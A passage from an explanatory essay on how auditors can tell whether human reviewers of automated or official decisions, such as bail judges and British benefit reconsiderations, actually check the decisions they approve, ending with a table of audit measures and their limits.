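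The experts' disagreement greatly affects Karin's result. If a decision counts as wrong only when both experts say so, 5% of the upheld decisions were wrong and she caught 18% of all mistakes. If one expert's opinion is enough, 15% of the upheld decisions were wrong, and she caught about 7% of all mistakes, assuming the number she corrected stays at 40. The agency should choose the rule before it sees the results and publish both figures.

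Adding more experts doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In an earlier experiment that Epping and colleagues reanalysed, students classified blood cells, only 10% of which were cancerous. Individual students missed 51% of the cancerous cells on average, and majority votes among seven of them missed even more. Experts who see few wrong decisions might share a similar bias. The agency can check for this by planting errors in the files it sends them.

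Sometimes the experts disagree because the rule is unclear. If they can't agree on what counts as a "good reason" for missing an appointment, blaming Karin for choosing one reading makes little sense. The agency should clarify the rule and leave those cases out of her score.

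## What can be learned from records of past reviews?

An auditor who can't plant test cases or commission blind re-decisions may still be able to get an organisation's records of past reviews. These can show that a reviewer had no time to read the file, or that people's chances depended on which reviewer got their case. It is much harder to tell from them whether the reviewers were right. Economists managed to do this for bail judges in one US city, and estimated that 90% of them did worse than the algorithm they could overrule. The few who did better had overruled it about as often as the rest.

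### Rates, minutes and paragraphs

The easiest thing to calculate is each reviewer's override or reversal rate. If most reviewers at Karin's benefits agency reverse about 6% of decisions and Petra reverses none, an auditor can start with Petra's files. But the rate doesn't show whether Petra or her colleagues are right. The bail study, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), found no significant relationship between how often judges overrode the algorithm and how well they did.

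Override rates can also change while the quality of decisions stays the same. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied bail judges facing re-election. Just before the vote, these judges became much more likely to follow the algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants, and soon afterwards they returned to normal. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed. The judges probably wanted to avoid blame for a release during a campaign, but an auditor who saw only the falling override rate might have concluded that they had stopped thinking or had learned to trust a good tool.

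Time per case is more informative when it is very short, because a file can stay open on the screen while the reviewer does something else. If a file has 30 pages of 300 words each, a reviewer who reads 300 words a minute needs half an hour to read it all. If she closes it after four minutes, she has skipped most of it. That may be fine, because one page can settle a case in which the claimant applied a year too late. The auditor should therefore work out how long the necessary reading takes for each type of case and count how often reviewers spend less time than that.

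Records of review time also need to cover the time spent making the decision. Bail hearings in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied generally lasted less than five minutes, and the judge typically asked the defendant nothing. But the judges had usually decided beforehand from a written report, so the length of the hearing doesn't show how long they spent on the case. Official statistics can instead make a review look longer than it was. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) took a median of 43 calendar days to reconsider a decision on a new claim for its main disability benefit in April 2026, according to DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026). That count runs from the claimant's request to the decision and includes any time in a queue, and how much of it was spent reading the case is unknown.

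An auditor can also compare the reviewer's reasons with those for the original decision. On Rightsnet, a British forum for benefits advisers, the thread *KPI's for mandatory reconsideration* opens with an adviser asking why so many reviews show "no sign of the original decision actually having been reconsidered". This complaint doesn't measure how often that happens. Copied text alone is also weak evidence, because a hundred people who missed the same deadline may deserve the same paragraph. A better check is whether the reviewer's reasons address what the person added on appeal. Dana's appeal included a neurologist's letter about a second stroke. If the insurer's reply repeats the first refusal without mentioning the letter, the reviewer probably didn't consider it.

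Original wording also doesn't prove that a reviewer thought about the case. A language model can write a different letter for every claimant and mention the new evidence in each, whether or not a person has read it.

### What the next stage finds

If a first reviewer upholds a decision and an independent one then reverses it, the first may have missed a mistake. There are unusually full figures on this for Personal Independence Payment (PIP), a British disability benefit. A claimant who disagrees with a decision must first ask the department for a "mandatory reconsideration", a kind of internal appeal, and can then go to an independent tribunal.

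DWP made 3.6 million initial decisions after an assessment between January 2021 and December 2025, and claimants asked for 710,000 reconsiderations. The department changed the award in 16% of those it completed. Claimants appealed after 34% of completed reconsiderations. DWP conceded before the hearing in 19% of these appeals, and tribunals overturned the decision in 65% of the appeals they heard.

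Tribunals overturned about 3% of all the initial decisions, or roughly 108,000. The department changed nearly 50,000 more through late concessions. Reconsideration, the internal review, changed at most about 114,000, so claimants got more decisions changed after the review than during it. The review therefore probably didn't catch most mistakes.

It doesn't prove the reviewers were careless, though. Two-thirds of reconsiderations never led to an appeal, and those claimants probably had weaker cases on average. A tribunal can also question the claimant in person and see documents the department never had.

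In 2019 the department began contacting claimants during reconsideration to collect more evidence. The share of all PIP reconsiderations that changed the award rose from 23% in January to 39% in December that year. There was no comparison group, so something else may have contributed, but many earlier reviewers had probably upheld decisions because nobody had asked the claimant for the missing facts. The share has since fallen to 26% in the three months to April 2026.

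An organisation can improve its record at the next stage by conceding its weakest cases early. When claimants appealed against a review of an existing PIP award, DWP conceded 45% of the appeals before a hearing and lost 80% of the cases that tribunals heard. The 80% excludes the concessions, so an auditor should add the concessions to the tribunal losses and divide the total by all the decisions that the first reviewer upheld, not just those appealed. If an external body upheld everything, its agreement would be weak evidence, because it might be a rubber stamp too. Tribunals do disagree with officials. They revised the decision in the claimant's favour in 60% of the social security and child support cases they heard between April and June 2026, according to *Tribunal statistics quarterly April to June 2026* (2026).

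### Do stronger cases win more often?

If a reviewer is rubber-stamping decisions, her reversals don't depend on the merits, so an auditor can sort past appeals by strength and see whether the stronger ones succeed more often. At Karin's agency, some claimants send payroll records that contradict the software, and others send nothing. If Karin reverses 20% of the first group and 2% of the second, something in the file is affecting her decisions. If she reverses 6% of both, she may not be looking at the payroll records.

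The auditor has to judge strength without relying on the reviewer's notes, which Karin could write to fit her decision. Even then, decisions that follow a sensible-looking pattern can be poor. When the bail judges overrode the algorithm, they tended to release defendants with fewer previous arrests and convictions and detain those with more. Yet most of these judges did worse than the algorithm. It had already counted the defendants' criminal records, so a judge who gave them extra weight may have been counting them twice.

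### When chance decides who gets the case

Comparing reviewers reveals more when they receive cases at random. Each reviewer then gets about the same mix of strong and weak claims, so any large difference in results must come from the reviewers. The gap between insurers in Medicare Advantage is harder to interpret because each insurer decides requests from its own members, who may differ from other insurers' members.

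Asylum courts provide the best-known example. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that studies by Ramji-Nogales and colleagues (2007) and Hangartner and colleagues (2025) found extreme differences in how likely judges were to grant protection, even though cases were assigned at random. The order of cases can matter too. Chen and colleagues (2016) found that decisions tended to alternate more than chance would predict, as if a judge who had just said yes felt the next answer should be no.

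If reviewers each decided 400 randomly assigned appeals and all had a long-run reversal rate of 30%, the standard deviation of their observed rates would be √(0.3 × 0.7 / 400), or 2.3 percentage points. About 95% of the reviewers would then have rates between 25% and 35%, so chance would not explain why one reviewer reversed 10% and another 50%.

The gap also sets a minimum on how many mistakes the two make. Let *p* be the share of appeals that deserve to succeed. A reviewer who reverses a share *R* must be wrong in at least |*R* − *p*| of her cases, because she has reversed that many too few or too many. Adding the two reviewers together gives

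error rate of A + error rate of B ≥ |*R*_A − *R*_B|

If the strict reviewer grants 10% of appeals and the generous one grants 50%, their error rates add up to at least 40%, so the average is at least 20%. The auditor can work this out without knowing the right answer to any appeal, but she can't tell who is making the mistakes. The strict reviewer may be perfect if 10% of appeals deserve to succeed, and the generous one may be if 50% do.

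The calculation assumes that every case has one right answer. Where the law leaves room for judgement, two reviewers may differ because they weigh the possible mistakes differently. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that a lenient judge may accept more crime in return for jailing fewer people who would have behaved, while a strict judge may accept jailing more such people in return for less crime.

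If no reviewer reverses anything, the gap between their reversal rates is zero, and so is the minimum. The reviewers may have seen only correct decisions, or they may be approving everything without checking it. Randomly assigning cases can't distinguish these explanations, because the reviewers' rates don't differ. The gap is also zero if every reviewer reverses 30% of cases, even though each might choose a different 30% if given the same cases. Bail judges who released similar shares of defendants still had quite different results.

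Cases must also be assigned to reviewers at random. In the bail court, judges rotated through day and night shifts. Night-time arrests might differ from daytime ones, so Angelova and colleagues compared judges within the same shifts. If a benefits agency gives its hardest appeals to its most experienced reviewer, she would look unusual because of the cases she was given.

### Did overruling the algorithm help?

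Sometimes later events show whether a decision was right. Bail decisions are well suited to this test because the judges in this city could legally consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again before the case ended.

Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic city. An algorithm scored each defendant from 1 to 6 for both risks and recommended release or detention. Judges saw the scores along with information the algorithm didn't use, such as whether the defendant was homeless. They overrode 12% of recommendations to release, 54% of recommendations to detain, and 18% of all recommendations.

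The overrides changed which defendants were jailed more than how many were. The algorithm recommended release for about 84% of defendants, and 83% were eventually released before trial. Green cites evidence that judges' overrides raised detention rates in several other US jurisdictions.

A judge might override the algorithm simply because she wants to release more people, which would be a difference in policy, not in skill. So the economists compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate:

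effect of the judge's discretion = misconduct rate among people she released − misconduct rate if the algorithm had released the same number

Nobody can observe the second rate. Say a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of them (15%) miss court or get arrested. The algorithm would also have released 80, but the judge released only 70 of those people. The other 10 stayed in jail, so the records can't show what they would have done outside. The share of judges who looked worse than the algorithm was as high as 98% if the researchers assumed that no jailed defendant would have misbehaved, and 0% if they assumed that all of them would have.

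Cases were assigned to judges at random, and some judges released nearly everyone, so the behaviour of their defendants roughly shows how a whole caseload would behave. The economists plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate of the people released, fitted a line and extended it to a release rate of 100%, where the estimated misconduct rate was 14.7%. They repeated this for defendants below each of a series of risk scores to estimate the algorithm's misconduct rate at every release rate they needed.

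By this method, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm. On average their discretion added 2.4 percentage points to the misconduct rate, an increase of about 15%, or some 300 extra offences a year. An estimated 69% did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release, though that figure is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 41% to 97%. The main result was similar when the economists counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent ones. It was also similar (at least 87%) when they extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and made no assumption about the remaining defendants.

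The other 10% beat the algorithm, apparently through skill, since judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, and the worse ones to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for serious violence while on release. The estimates are too noisy to label individual judges, however, so an auditor could use this method to assess a court but not to discipline a particular judge.

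### Why the bail result may not travel

Other research gives reason to doubt that people should always follow the software. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports that in the field trial of the Public Safety Assessment, the tool alone was wrong more often than the judges and tended to be too harsh.

The two tools differ in that the mid-Atlantic city built its algorithm on its own defendants and updated it several times. The trial also tested a narrower choice, between cash bail and release on a signature. Overruling a tool may well help when it is too harsh, but mostly adds noise when it is well fitted. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the cases used by Kleinberg and colleagues with weaker assumptions about what judges want, and estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. This estimate measures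 something slightly different, but it shows how much the size of the problem depends on method.

Evidence from outside the courts is also mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite a study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in which managers who often overrode a hiring recommendation hired worse employees. They also cite Finkelstein and colleagues (2022), who found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less than other patients do, perhaps because they know when an exception makes sense.

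Even for bail, an arrest is an imperfect measure of crime because it depends partly on where the police are looking. Many other decisions have no later event to check them against. If an insurer refuses Dana three weeks of rehabilitation and she never gets it, her records can't show how well she would have recovered with it. Michigan's agency couldn't have learned from later events whether a claimant had meant to lie. In such cases an auditor needs experts to judge the files.

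### The department that counted upheld decisions

Tracking reviewers can also change how they behave. In response to a freedom of information request in May 2017, DWP listed two key measures for mandatory reconsiderations. Staff should clear 90% of them on time, and "80% of the original decisions are to be upheld". In 2016–17, staff cleared 70.2% on time and upheld 87.5% of the original decisions, according to the Rightsnet thread.

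Critics read the second measure as a target for turning people down. The Independent's *Department for Work and Pensions 'has outrageous target' to reject 80%* reports that Sir Henry Brooke, a former judge, accused managers of rewarding staff who refused claimants, and that the charity Parkinson's UK called the targets disgraceful. Others had told Parliament's Work and Pensions Committee that reconsiderations "rubber stamp" the first decision. The committee asked how a target for upholding decisions could be compatible with finding wrong decisions, according to Disability Rights UK's *Victory for claimants as Government agrees to reform PIP & ESA process*.

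The department said that its critics had misunderstood the 80% figure, which it used to gauge the original decisions. It explained that a team might need training if reviewers changed more than a fifth of its decisions. Two days after his first criticism, Brooke acknowledged this explanation in *Mandatory reconsiderations* (2017), but noted that the department's first answer had clearly said the opposite, which he blamed on sloppy language. In June the department added that reviewers had no target for how many decisions to uphold. In January 2018 a minister, Baroness Buscombe, told Parliament that there had never been such a target and that the department had stopped using the measure because of the confusion (Parallel Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2018).

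Even on the department's account, the measure was poor because it couldn't separate good decisions from lax reviews. If reviewers never change a correct decision, changing 12.5% of decisions could mean that 12.5% were wrong and reviewers caught them all, or that half were wrong and reviewers caught a quarter of those. A team with lax reviewers would have looked excellent. A manager responsible for both the team and its reviewers could also improve the figure by encouraging reviewers to agree, even if nobody set them a target.

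It is unclear whether that happened. Reviewers could have changed 20% of decisions instead of 12.5% and still met the measure, so they were not upholding decisions just to reach 80%. PIP wasn't part of the measure, yet only 18% of PIP reconsiderations succeeded, according to The Independent, compared with 65% of the cases that reached a tribunal. Reviewers were evidently reluctant to change decisions even where the measure didn't apply. The overall share upheld was 81.9% between April and October 2017, according to an answer to Parliament published on Parallel Parliament, but the answer doesn't list the benefits it covers, so the drop from 87.5% may not reflect the bad publicity.

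If the measure distorted the reviews, dropping it should have led to more changes at reconsideration and fewer reversals by tribunals for the benefits it covered, compared with PIP. DWP could have checked this from its own records. Officials made most of these decisions, so the case shows how a department reviews its staff's decisions rather than an algorithm's. But an agency could just as easily judge its software by how often reviewers uphold its decisions, and would then have the same reason to prefer reviewers who agree.

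### An audit table

| Measure | What it can show | What it can't show | How people can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override or reversal rate, by reviewer | Who differs from colleagues | Who is right | Change a few cases that don't matter |
| Time per case | That a reviewer can't have read the file | That she thought about it | Leave files open on the screen |
| Wording of the reasons | That the reviewer probably ignored new evidence | That fresh wording reflects fresh thought | Let software write a different letter each time |
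| Reversals at the next stage | Mistakes the first reviewer may have let through | Mistakes that nobody took further | Concede weak cases before the hearing |
| Link between reversals and strength of case | That something in the file affects the result | That the reviewer weighs it correctly | Reverse whenever the feature the auditor checks is present |
| Differences between reviewers who get cases at random | That the result depends on the reviewer | Who is right, or anything at all if nobody reverses | Agree on a common rate |
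| Outcomes after overrides | Whether reviewers predict better than the software | What detained or refused people would have done, without further assumptions | Refuse doubtful cases, so that failures never appear |
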